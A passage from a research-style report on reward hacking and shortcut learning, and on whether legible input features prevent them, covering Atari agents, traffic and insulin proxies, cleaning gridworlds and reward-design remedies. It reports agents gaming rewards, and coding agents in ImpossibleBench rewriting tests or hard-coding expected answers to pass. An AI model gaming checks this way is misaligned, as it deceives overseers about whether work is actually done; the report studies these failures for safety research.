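| Coding agents | Tests as a stand-in for the task | No, but hiding the tests helps |
| Cleaning gridworld | A sensor that can't see covered dirt | No, the inputs were already legible |

In the racing game CoastRunners, an agent steered its boat in circles to collect power-ups instead of following the track. Leike and colleagues' version is a small circular track with arrows on some squares. The agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow square in the right direction, so moving back and forth over a single arrow earns as many points as racing.

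GPT-5-mini fell into this loop in Çağatan and Zhao's experiments, even though it had a readable map of the track. Its reasoning described the oscillation, but it kept oscillating. Qwen3-235B-Thinking received the same map and completed laps, scoring 48.4 on the true reward against GPT-5-mini's 12.7, so the legibility of the inputs can't explain the difference. Telling a related model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps raised its true score from −9.1 to 22.0, which suggests that missing instructions explain some of the failures. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models on the visible reward, which widened the gap between it and the true reward.

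In 2018, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter reported an agent that found a bug in the game Qbert. After the first level it jumped around in a seemingly random pattern, the platforms began to blink, and the game awarded it a huge number of points. This agent saw pixels, but one given only the player's position and the colours of the platforms could probably learn the same trick. A short feature list could block a bug that depends on a detail it leaves out, such as the exact timing of a frame, but only by luck, since nobody can choose features to block an unknown bug.

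**Simulators.** Skalse and colleagues describe an agent in Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, that learned to cartwheel so fast that it broke the simulator. An agent in this task usually receives the positions and speeds of the body's parts, which a person can read. The fault is in how the simulator models the effects of actions, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that the impossibility theorem also holds for this kind of fault.

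The same work limits the damage in finite problems with rewards between 0 and 1. If the simulator's transition probabilities are off by at most 0.001 and $\gamma = 0.9$, one policy can't be better by more than 0.1 points in the simulator while the other is better by more than 0.1 points in reality, on a scale that runs to 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is 10 points on a scale that runs to 100. A more accurate simulator or a shorter planning horizon tightens the limit. A feature list doesn't, because the same limit applies to every set of policies, including those a bottleneck allows.

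In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed proxy rewards, five of which led to a low true reward. All five were in tasks with legible inputs: traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing. Neither of the two proxies in the pixel-based game Riverraid led to a low true reward, although some agents there exploited a bug that kept their plane from moving. Two proxies are too few to suggest that pixels are safer, but the other results show that legible inputs don't prevent reward hacking.

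In one of the traffic tasks, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. It saw only the positions and speeds of its own car and those nearby, and its proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped the car on the slip road so that the many cars already on the motorway didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time, because the stopped car never arrived.

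Pan and colleagues also found some support for restricting agents. In the pandemic task, when more random testing gave the agent better information about infections, its proxy reward stayed about the same and its true reward fell slightly. In a traffic task, agents that could set their acceleration more finely also had a similar proxy reward but a lower true reward. Coarser inputs and actions may therefore reduce hacking somewhat, though neither fixes the flaw in the reward.

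**Coding agents.** Limiting a coding agent to human-legible inputs wouldn't change anything, because people can already read the instructions, code and tests it works from. Wang and colleagues put test rewriting in the same category as tricks with camera angles, since in both cases the agent interferes with what people use to check its work. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) cites evidence that agents can get almost perfect scores on some major benchmarks by hacking alone.

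Withholding an input can reduce reward hacking. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives coding agents tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests, which is an input restriction, cut successful cheating to nearly zero but also made agents worse at the original, solvable tasks. Honest performance recovered when agents could read the tests but not change them, which is an action restriction. Read-only access stopped agents from rewriting tests, the main way Claude Opus 4.1 cheated, but they could still write code that recognised the test cases and returned the expected answers.

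*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests a robot much like the one in this report's running example. The robot moves around a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. It can pick up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to a bin, or cover dirt with a rug. The proxy counts the squares that don't look dirty, and the true reward counts deliveries to the bin. The robot's inputs are all legible: the contents of every square, its own position, and whether it is carrying dirt.

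| | Trained on the proxy | Trained with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Final proxy score (maximum 24) | 23 | 23 |
| Deliveries (maximum 4) | 0 | 2 |
| Times it covered dirt | 2 | 0 |

The penalty applied whenever the agent covered dirt or ended an episode still carrying some. The penalised agent stopped covering dirt, but the penalty may not be the only reason. This agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. Both agents trained and ran on a single fixed layout.

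Osei proves that the proxy's gain over an episode equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalised events. The penalised agent's gain of 3 comes from two deliveries and one penalised event. Since the agent never covered dirt, that event must be a unit it picked up and failed to deliver, but the text describes its final policy as never abandoning units. The baseline's figures are also slightly inconsistent, because Osei lists a gain of 2 although the proxy score rises from 20 to 23.

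Hiding the dirt from this agent might not have helped, because on a fixed layout it can already infer where the dirt is from its position. Removing the "cover" action would have been far more effective. The agent could then have at most one undelivered unit in its hands, so by Osei's equation deliveries could fall short of the proxy's gain by at most one. To reach the maximum proxy score, it would have to deliver at least three of the four units.

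## Writing the reward in the same features

A designer who has named features for the policy can use the same features to write the reward. Delfosse and colleagues let an expert add a weighted sum of them to the game's own reward:

$$R^{\text{exp}}(\Gamma_t) = \sum_{g_t \in \Gamma_t} \alpha_{g_t}\, g_t.$$

Here $\Gamma_t$ is the list of feature values at time $t$, and $\alpha_{g_t}$ is the weight the expert gives to the feature $g_t$. A positive weight rewards the agent for a high feature value, and a negative weight penalises the agent for one. Such a formula would make no sense for pixels, because the brightness of a single pixel is neither good nor bad.

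Weighted sums also make it easier to learn a reward from people. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) explains that a short list of features leaves fewer possible rewards, so a robot needs less human input to find a good one.

An added reward can speed up learning too. In Pong, an agent that moves at random needs about 2,230 steps to win a point. When Delfosse and colleagues also rewarded the agent for keeping its paddle level with the ball, a beginner agent hit a winning shot about every 820 steps.

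### Kangaroo and Skiing

In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb from the bottom floor to the top, where monkeys are holding her joey. She also earns points for punching monkeys, and Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tended to stay at the bottom and punch. They added a reward for progress along the route, which runs left on some platforms and right on others. Agents earned reward for each pixel they moved in the route's direction, and a fifth as much for each pixel they moved up. Only agents with this added reward completed the level.

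The expert had also removed all eight actions that combine a punch with a direction, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The guided agents earned more game points than the unguided ones. The unguided agents may therefore have stayed at the bottom partly because they never found the route, not only because punching was better rewarded.

Skiing was harder to fix. The game deducts points for every second and gives a large reward at the end for the number of gates the skier went through. An agent has trouble linking that final reward to much earlier steering decisions. Delfosse and colleagues therefore added a reward based on the horizontal distance to the two flags of the next gate, and the agent learned to stop between the flags.

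Stopping makes sense when the agent is rewarded at every step. Suppose it earns one point for each step it spends lined up with the gate. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that stops there collects 100 points, while one that skis on and spends half its time out of line collects about 50.

Delfosse and colleagues then added a term for downhill speed. The resulting agents came close to human scores, while unguided agents did worse than random play. People can still get the sign wrong in a weighted sum that is easy to read. As printed, the corrected formula adds the changes in distance with positive weights, which would reward the agent for moving away from the flags unless distances count as negative.

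Researchers call rewards for intermediate steps shaping rewards. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, warn that shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based". To write a potential-based reward, the designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, and the agent earns $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ when it moves from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole run, the discounted terms cancel:

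$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The total depends only on the starting state, so every policy receives the same amount and their ranking stays the same. This rules out the Skiing failure, but it also limits what shaping can repair. A potential-based reward could help an agent find the route in Kangaroo, but it couldn't make climbing the best policy if punching really earned more.

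Other shaping rewards can go wrong even when they are small. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent earns a large reward for reaching the final goal but then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn more. If a useful intermediate state carries even a small reward, the agent gets a higher average reward by staying in that state forever.

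### The brick turned upside down

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm's inputs were all readable quantities: its joint angles and speeds, the position and orientation of both bricks, and their distances from the gripper.

When the arm earned one point only for stacking the bricks, it never learned the full task, because random movements almost never stack bricks. Popov and colleagues added 0.25 points for lifting the first brick at least three centimetres above the table, and the arm slowly learned to grasp. Adding another 0.125 points for reaching the brick made it learn to grasp faster, but it still didn't stack. It learned the whole task only when it also earned a little for moving towards the first brick and, once it had grasped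 that brick, towards the second.

Several earlier versions of these rewards failed. In one, the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In another, it held on to the brick because letting go would have meant losing the grasping reward before earning the stacking reward. In a third, it flipped the brick over, which Popov and colleagues attribute to a grasping reward "calculated with the wrong reference point on the brick".

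According to Krakovna and colleagues, that reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face. Turning the brick upside down raises this face without lifting the brick. They say a fuller description of the task would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. The height of the bottom face is a legible feature. The arm's inputs also included the brick's orientation, which would have shown that it was upside down, but the reward did not use it.

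Popov and colleagues also found a way to avoid most of this design work. They started each attempt from a random moment in a successful run, so the arm was often already close to stacking the bricks. The arm then learned the task within a million steps, with one point for stacking as its only reward. This method requires a person or a trained controller that can already do the task.

### Wrong weights, wrong quantities and wrong places

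Pan and colleagues sort faulty rewards into three classes:

- **Misweighting:** the reward includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative importance. A city that wants short journeys and low emissions might penalise acceleration too little.
- **Ontological misspecification:** the reward uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of journey time.
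- **Scope misspecification:** the reward measures the quantity over too small an area or period. A city that monitors speed only on motorways may push congestion onto local streets.

Their nine proxy rewards divide as follows.

| Class | Proxies tested | Proxies that led to a low true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 |
| Ontological | 4 | 3 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 |

Pan and colleagues built these examples by hand, so the proportions don't measure how often each fault causes harm in practice. But the examples show that tuning the weights may not help if the designer has picked the wrong quantity.

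Four of the nine proxies came from a traffic simulator with two road layouts. One layout was the motorway merge. In the other, four lanes narrowed to two and then to one, and the agent controlled one to four cars among 10 to 20 others that imitated human drivers. The agent set its cars' acceleration, and the true reward favoured short journeys and gentle driving.

Penalising acceleration too little did no harm. Of the other three proxies, one penalised lane changes too little, another replaced journey time with average speed, and the third measured speed only near the merge. With all three, the true reward fell as Pan and colleagues made the network larger. Each time, the agent switched suddenly to a different kind of behaviour once the network passed a certain size, as when larger networks parked a car on the slip road. A designer who tried the average-speed reward on a small network would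 have seen sensible driving and had no warning of the switch.

Checking whether the proxy and the true reward usually rise together wouldn't have caught most of these failures, because the two were positively correlated in most cases, including some where the agent hacked the proxy. Only the average-speed proxy was negatively correlated with the true reward. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. None of the detectors in their main comparison was reliable on every task.

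In the pandemic task, the agent could tighten, relax or keep the current restrictions, and the proxy left out the political damage they could cause. Larger networks tightened the rules earlier. This kept intensive care admissions and the average level of restrictions low, but it meant strict rules when the public could see few signs of infection.

The insulin task shows that a "true" reward also depends on whose interests it represents. The proxy reward measured health risk, and the true reward measured the expected cost to the patient, counting $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used so much more insulin that treatment cost more overall. A patient who could easily afford the insulin might prefer the larger network.

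### What an omitted feature can cost

Suppose a cleaning robot splits ten units of effort between cleanliness, $x$, and care for the things in the room, $y$. Its owner's utility is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. The best split is five units each, which gives $2\sqrt{5} \approx 4.47$. If the reward counts only cleanliness, the robot spends all ten units on it, and the owner's utility is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$.

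Now suppose the utility is $\ln x + \ln y$. An even split gives 3.22. Utility drops to about −2.3 when care falls to 0.01 units, and to about −11.5 when care falls to a millionth of a unit. The robot can always gain a little more cleanliness by taking a little more from care, so utility can keep falling without limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this result. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

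- The person's utility $U$ is continuous and rises with each of $L$ attributes of the world.
- The attributes compete for shared resources. A state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is continuous and also rises with every attribute.
- The reward is continuous, rises with each attribute it includes, and omits at least one attribute.
- The agent keeps raising the reward towards its highest possible value, or without limit if there is none.
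- For every level of utility $u$, the possible states with utility of at least $u$ form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes the result either impossible or worse than $u$.

Under these assumptions, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the agent will eventually push utility down to or below any level $u$, however low. If the reward does not steadily approach a maximum, utility may recover temporarily, but it will keep falling back to that level.

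The proof starts with the state that has the highest reward among all possible states with utility of at least $u$. Lowering an omitted attribute slightly frees resources to raise a rewarded one, which gives another possible state with a higher reward. The highest reward among all possible states must therefore occur where utility is below $u$.

The loss depends on the assumptions in the example. If the owner's utility is $x + y$, spending all ten units on cleaning gives 10, the same as any other split, so omitting care loses nothing. If care requires no effort, the robot has no reason to neglect it. If the utility is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, spending everything on cleaning lowers it no further than 3.16, because care can't fall below zero. The logarithm only illustrates unlimited loss, since the theorem requires a utility that is also defined for negative values. The utility $-e^{-x} - e^{-y}$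 meets every condition. If care can become negative, this utility is about −148 when $y = -5$, and it keeps falling as $y$ decreases.

The theorem applies more naturally to systems that can severely degrade something people value than to a cleaning robot in one room, which can break only so many vases. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. In their simulation, the system began with high diversity and well-being. Total utility eventually fell below its starting value whichever two attributes they rewarded.

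A weighted sum can still fail when it includes every attribute. Suppose the reward is $1.1x + y$, which includes both cleanliness and care but slightly overweights cleanliness. The robot still spends all ten units on cleaning, and the owner's utility is still 3.16. If the designer uses $\sqrt{x}$ and $\sqrt{y}$ as the features and keeps the same weights, the robot spends about 5.5 units on cleaning, and utility is within 0.01 of the best possible. A designer therefore has to decide both which features to include and how the value of each one levels off.

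*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) notes that most recorded reward hacks are harmless and that designers can usually fix them by changing the objective. It says it is unclear whether scenarios like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's are easy to avoid. But it proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective based on outcomes will cause a catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something useful. Pan and colleagues' smaller networks, which merged properly under the same faulty reward, are a modest practical parallel.

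Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to make the agent leave every omitted attribute as it found it, so that any gain in reward is a real gain. This is hard when nobody has listed those attributes. The other is to keep updating the reward. If the robot spends two units on cleaning and eight on care, a little more cleaning is worth twice as much to the owner as the same amount of care. The owner can reward cleaning until the split is even and then stop. This works only if the robot wastes no resources and changes things slowly enough for the owner to react. The owner must also know that care matters and notice how much of it remains.

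### Repairing the list

Other researchers have tried to make agents less dependent on the designer's first attempt. Under inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Inverse Reward Design*, the robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. The method assumes that a designer tends to choose weights $\tilde w$ that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

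$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \tilde w\,]\big).$$

Here $w^*$ are the true weights, $\phi(\xi)$ are the features of the path $\xi$ that the robot takes in training, and $\beta$ describes how good the designer is at choosing weights. The robot infers a range of plausible true weights from $\tilde w$, then picks a path that does well even under the weights in that range that score it lowest.

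Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in grid worlds where the training maps contained dirt, grass and targets, and 5% of each test map was lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, where there was none, so the robot had no reason to rely on the designer's weight. The robot reliably avoided lava when it had a feature for it. It did almost as well when it had 50 raw measurements of each square instead.

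The method did worse when the reward used the output of a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and targets, and could mistake lava for a target. This condition most resembles a designer's incomplete list of legible features, so the method works least well in the case where a confined agent most needs it. A cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method only in small grid worlds, with rewards that are weighted sums of features.

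If the list lacks a feature, a person can teach it to the robot. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu and Tomlin, 2020) proposed that a robot should ask for help when its existing features can't explain a person's correction. Suppose someone pushes a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee away from a laptop, but the robot has no feature for distance from the laptop. To teach the feature, the person moves the arm from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance while the robot records the states along the way. The robot then trains a network whose value falls along this path, so the person never has to supply a number. A path of 20 states gives 190 ordered pairs to learn from.

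Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a physical arm with seven joints, where the learned features closely matched the intended ones. They also ran a study with non-experts, which they held online with a simulated arm because of the pandemic. The participants were able to teach useful features. When the robot had to learn every feature from scratch, it usually did better than a method that learned the reward directly from raw states, but the advantage was less clear when novices taught the features.

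Adding a new feature is the most direct way to repair an omission, but someone first has to notice the robot doing something wrong. The raw state must also contain the missing information, and a confined agent's policy would need access to the new feature. Since the feature is a trained network, its value may not always match the name the person gives it.

Language models raise the same problem, because developers often train them with a reward model that predicts which of two answers people prefer. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) puts a concept bottleneck inside the reward model. The reward model scores each answer on ten concepts, including helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and safety, and adds up the scores with weights that depend on the prompt. To reduce the number of labels needed, the method selects those likely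 to be most informative. This improved concept predictions faster than random labelling did, while accuracy on preferences stayed about the same.

The test couldn't reveal a missing concept, because Laguna and colleagues calculated the preference labels as a weighted sum of the same ten concepts on the list. A judge based on GPT-4o supplied the concept labels for the dataset of about 64,000 prompts. The researchers also measured only how well the model predicted labels, so the results don't show whether a language model trained on this reward would learn to game it.

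*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a method meant to prevent omissions before training starts. The designer lists the goals of a task and keeps asking why each one matters. "Avoid traffic", for example, leads to "minimise time". The designer then finds something measurable for each basic goal, such as trip duration in seconds. This would have led Pan and colleagues' traffic designer towards journey time instead of average speed.

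An algorithm then uses a diagram of causes and effects to pick the cheapest set of measurements that covers all the goals. It can drop a measurement if the set already covers all its direct causes. Finally, a person compares pairs of imagined outcomes, and each answer rules out some of the possible weights. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of reward terms.

Shi and Knox report no experiments. Their method assumes that every goal has a measurable stand-in and that the designer can work out the causal links, so a mistake in the causal diagram could again leave something that matters out of the reward. If the diagram showed speed as the only cause of broken vases, the algorithm could drop breakages from the reward and keep speed. A robot that broke a vase while driving slowly would then receive no penalty.

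## Finding and correcting an agent that acts for the wrong reason

An agent with a sound reward and accurate features can still learn a shortcut, and this won't show in its score until circumstances change. Someone has to notice that the agent is doing the right thing for the wrong reason, and then find a way to stop it from using the shortcut. Supporters of legible features expect the method to be especially useful here, and their best evidence comes from the video game Pong.

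### The wrong paddle

In Pong, two players move their paddles up and down to return a ball. Delfosse and colleagues trained a SCoBot, an agent whose decision tree picks actions from named relations between objects, and it played the game well. When they followed the tree's path to a decision, they found that the agent had picked its move by comparing the heights of the two paddles and was largely ignoring the ball.

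This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball up and down with a slight delay. Delfosse and colleagues ran a random player for 100,000 frames, recorded the positions every ten frames, and found a correlation of 99.6% between the vertical positions of the opponent's paddle and the ball. If the ball's vertical position is spread evenly over the 156 pixels in which a paddle can move, guessing it from the opponent's position gives a typical error of about 4 pixels. That is accurate enough to play with, since the agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may have made the opponent's paddle the more reliable guide.

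Pixel agents had the same problem, but importance maps, the usual way of inspecting them, had not exposed it. These maps mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's decision. In Pong, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agent watched the ball and aimed past its opponent. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left its play unchanged, both pixel agents and SCoBots dropped to the level of random play.

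The maps did include the opponent's paddle, but a map shows only where a network is sensitive, not how it uses the information. An agent that looks at the opponent to aim its shots could produce the same map as one that does so to locate the ball. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracked the attention of ten pixel agents on each of three custom versions of Pong throughout training. Attention went first to the displayed scores, then to the ball, then to the opponent's paddle, and finally to the agent's own paddle, at about the time the agents began to play better. Tracking attention this way shows when an agent starts to attend to the opponent, but not why.

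To repair the SCoBot, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from its list of objects and retrained it. The new agent did as well as the old one in ordinary Pong, so the shortcut had brought no visible advantage. It also did well against the invisible opponent, which was inevitable because an agent with no feature for the opponent receives the same input whether or not the opponent is visible. Its success in ordinary Pong is more informative, because it shows that the agent could win without watching its opponent, by hitting steep shots that were hard to return.

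Changing the reward worked too. Agents that earned extra reward for keeping their paddle level with the ball didn't learn to rely on the opponent. This could be the better fix when an agent needs the suspect feature for something else.

### Legible inputs, same shortcut

Experiments that Blüml and colleagues published in April 2025 complicate the story. They trained agents with the same algorithm, PPO, on six kinds of input. One was ordinary pixels, and one was a feature vector that listed each object's properties, such as its position and size. The other four were images with the background masked out:

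- Object masks kept the objects as they appear in the game.
- Binary masks replaced every object with a white box.
- Class masks gave each type of object its own colour.
- Planes put each type of object in a separate image.

Each agent trained on the ordinary game for 40 million frames. Blüml and colleagues then tested it on altered versions without further training. In one version of Pong, the opponent stood still while the ball moved towards the agent.

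| Input | Pong | Opponent stands still | Opponent hidden | River Raid | River straightened | Colours changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 21 | −4 | not reported | 7,849 | 6,689 | 393 |
| Object masks | 21 | 20 | 21 | 7,939 | 2,904 | 7,674 |
| Binary masks | 21 | 11 | 21 | 8,077 | 2,705 | 8,179 |
| Class masks | 21 | 8 | 21 | 8,160 | 2,833 | 8,164 |
| Planes | 21 | 12 | 21 | 7,954 | 2,932 | 7,995 |
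| Feature vector | 21 | −21 | −21 | 3,934 | 3,063 | 3,583 |

All six agents had a perfect score in ordinary Pong. Against an opponent that stood still, the agent with a vector of legible features lost every point, doing worse than the pixel agent. The masked agents scored between 8 and 20, although they could see the opponent's paddle and could have used the same shortcut. Their results varied a good deal, with a margin of error from about −2 to 20 for binary masks and planes, so some of these agents may well have relied on the opponent. The gap remained in a harder test where the game repeated some actions at random. The feature-vector agent scored −19 in that test, and the masked agents scored between 3 and 17.

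Blüml and colleagues attribute the difference to a bias towards nearby objects. The agents that see images use convolutional networks, which start by combining neighbouring pixels. Just before the agent has to hit the ball, the ball is next to its paddle and the opponent is on the far side of the screen, so the ball is the easier cue to learn. In a feature vector, the heights of the ball and the opponent are separate numbers, and a network can use either equally easily, whatever the object's distance from the paddle.

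This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because the pixel agent had the same kind of network and still lost. Blüml and colleagues think that masking the background also helped, but they did not test the two causes separately. The training algorithm also seems to matter, since a pixel agent trained with another algorithm, C51, scored 18 against the opponent that stood still. A designer can also build a similar bias into a list of legible features. Derstroff and colleagues did this by measuring positions relative to the player, which made their transformer much more robust in altered games.

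Legible inputs therefore did not prevent the shortcut in Pong, and they revealed it only with the help of the decision tree. The feature-vector agent in the masking experiments was a neural network, so nobody could have found its shortcut by reading it. The masked agents mostly avoided the shortcut, but people had to run the altered game to confirm this, because they couldn't read those agents either.

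### A river the agents couldn't see

In River Raid, the player flies a jet along a river, shoots at targets and must avoid the banks. The masks hide the river because it counts as background, but the masked agents still scored slightly more than the pixel agent in the ordinary game. Blüml and colleagues point out that an agent can learn the river by playing, so it can pick up where to steer without seeing a bank.

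They then replaced the river with a straight channel of constant width. The masked agents fell to between 2,700 and 2,900 points, while the pixel agent still scored about 6,700. The straight river isn't harder in itself, since a pixel agent trained with the DQN algorithm scored about 9,000 points on the ordinary river and 13,100 on the straight one.

Here, leaving out the river banks created the shortcut. Without them, the agents had to rely on something else that correlated with correct steering on the familiar river, presumably the jet's position and the objects it passed. A designer who checked only the training score would have concluded that the banks were safe to leave out. The cleaning robot's designer could make the same mistake if the vase stayed in one place throughout training and moved only later.

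Leaving information out also protected the masked agents in one respect. When Blüml and colleagues changed the game's colours, the pixel agent's score fell to 393 points, while the masked agents' scores barely changed. Where the jet should fly depends on the banks, not on colour. The training score was the same in both cases, so the designer couldn't have used it to tell which omission was harmless.

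Putting a feature in the input also doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it. In Ms. Pac-Man, the masks hide the walls of the maze. In the maze used for training, the masked agents scored between 4,500 and 7,200, while the pixel agent, which could see the walls, scored 3,200. In the game's second maze, which no agent had reached in training, the masked agents scored between 260 and 440 and the pixel agent scored 168. Because the maze never changed during training, the pixel agent had little reason to look at the walls either. A designer who adds a missing feature may also have to vary it during training.

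### Easier games, lower scores

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended this kind of test to 33 Atari games with HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations. The games' source code isn't public, so they change each game by overwriting values in its memory while it runs. To make Pong's opponent stand still, for instance, the program keeps restoring the opponent's previous vertical position while the ball is moving towards the agent.

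Most of the variations make a game easier or change only its appearance. An agent's failure on an easier version is stronger evidence that it relied on a shortcut than failure on a harder version, which could be due to the added difficulty.

Blüml and colleagues recruited people online to check that the variations were easier. Each participant practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played a variation for 15 minutes. The paper gives the number of participants as both 128 and 134. According to its appendix, 160 people completed the study, and 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who stopped playing or had technical problems. People did better on the variation in 13 of the 15 games, slightly worse in one and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man. Everyone played the variation last, so practice may account for some of the improvement, but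 probably not for a fivefold increase like the one in Frostbite.

The table gives average scores before and after the change for four games. The pixel agent is the one trained with PPO.

| Change to the game | People | Pixel agent | SCoBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars are parked | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 30 → 41 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks stay still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 1,931 → 70 |
| Boxing: player changes colour | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 51 → 51 |
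| Ms. Pac-Man: new maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,620 → 90 |

Over 32 variations of 17 games, every type of agent lost performance. SCoBots lost the least, about 20%, which is encouraging for legible features. But that figure averages only the middle half of the results, so SCoBots could still have failed almost completely in some games. They lost less than 30% on nine of the 15 games that people had also played. Losing the least performance also doesn't mean scoring the highest. IMPALA, a pixel agent with a larger network, lost more than half its performance on 10 of those 15 games, but its average score across all the variations was still higher than an expert human's on the original games.

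Agents that receive objects instead of pixels coped well with changes of colour but failed under most changes to the rules. When the cars in Freeway were parked, a neural agent with a plain feature vector never crossed the road, while the SCoBot did better than before. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between drifting blocks of ice, the same neural agent's score fell from 2,821 points to 60 when the blocks stopped drifting. Blüml and colleagues conclude that describing the world as objects helps but isn't enough.

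They also treat these failures as proof of shortcuts, which seems too strong, because an easier game can still be unfamiliar. An agent that correctly judged when to jump onto a moving block may never have encountered a stationary one, and a network's output in such a state can be more or less arbitrary.

Some of the failures may also come from the reward. In Kangaroo, Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts, so that the mother kangaroo could walk safely to her joey. People's average score rose from 460 to 2,431. The pixel agents, which had scored between about 6,200 and 14,300 in the ordinary game, now averaged 81 or less. If these agents had learned to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys, they were following the reward rather than misreading a cue, and the change removed their source of points.

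The evidence from Pong is stronger because the tree identified the feature, the altered game confirmed that the agent depended on it, and removing the feature fixed the agent.

### A test procedure

Those parts suggest a procedure a builder could follow with any confined agent. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and some of the details below are inferences from the experiments.

1. **Read the policy.** Collect states from ordinary play, follow the tree to each decision, and record which features it used. A feature that should matter but hardly appears is as revealing as an odd one that appears often. In Pong, the missing feature was the ball.
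2. **Name the suspect feature** and the feature it may be standing in for. Measure how closely the two go together in the trained agent's own games, because a random player may see different situations.
3. **Break the correlation.** Change the environment so that the two features vary independently, but keep the suspect's values within their normal range. A motionless opponent is a better test than a hidden one, because hiding an object may feed the network a value it has never met, which could upset it for that reason alone. If the environment can't be changed, overwrite the suspect feature with its value from another moment and recompute every relation that depends on it.
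4. **Retest without further training.** Make sure that the altered task is still solvable, either by asking people to play it or by training a fresh agent on it.
5. **Prune the feature,** together with every relation computed from it, and train again.
6. **Retest again,** on the original task, on the altered one, and on alterations that played no part in the diagnosis. The original task shows what the removal cost. The new alterations matter because the agent may have moved on to another cue.

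One altered game is a weak test, because the result can depend on details that seem unimportant. The masking experiments and the HackAtari study took their C51 agents from the same public collection. Against Pong's motionless opponent, C51 scored 18 when the game carried out every action and 1 when it repeated actions at random. In the HackAtari study, which also used random repeats, C51 scored −13.

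Reading the policy can also fail if the policy is too long. In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) warn that rules for picking individual joystick moves often become too complex to read. In their alternative, NEXUS, a short set of rules picks a skill, such as returning to the surface when a submarine is low on oxygen, and a neural network carries it out. They report that the resulting agents are less prone to reward hacking and cope better with simplified games than ordinary neural agents. A person can check the rules to see why the submarine surfaced, but if one of the skills were "return the ball", its network could watch the opponent's paddle and the rules wouldn't show it.

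Some faults would remain after all six steps. Reading the policy shows how the agent uses the features it has, but not that one is missing. The policy of a masked River Raid agent would contain no reference to the river, and a tester would find the problem only if they thought to change the river's course. The procedure also depends on a person finding a feature suspicious. An expert who thought it natural to watch the opponent might have read the Pong tree and seen no problem. Varying as many things as possible, as HackAtari does, reduces this dependence, but only for things that someone has thought of varying and is able to vary. On a real robot, some correlations may be impractical to break.

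Testing an agent on variations of its environment can also miss a faulty reward. An agent that scores by punching monkeys will keep its high score in every variation that still has monkeys.

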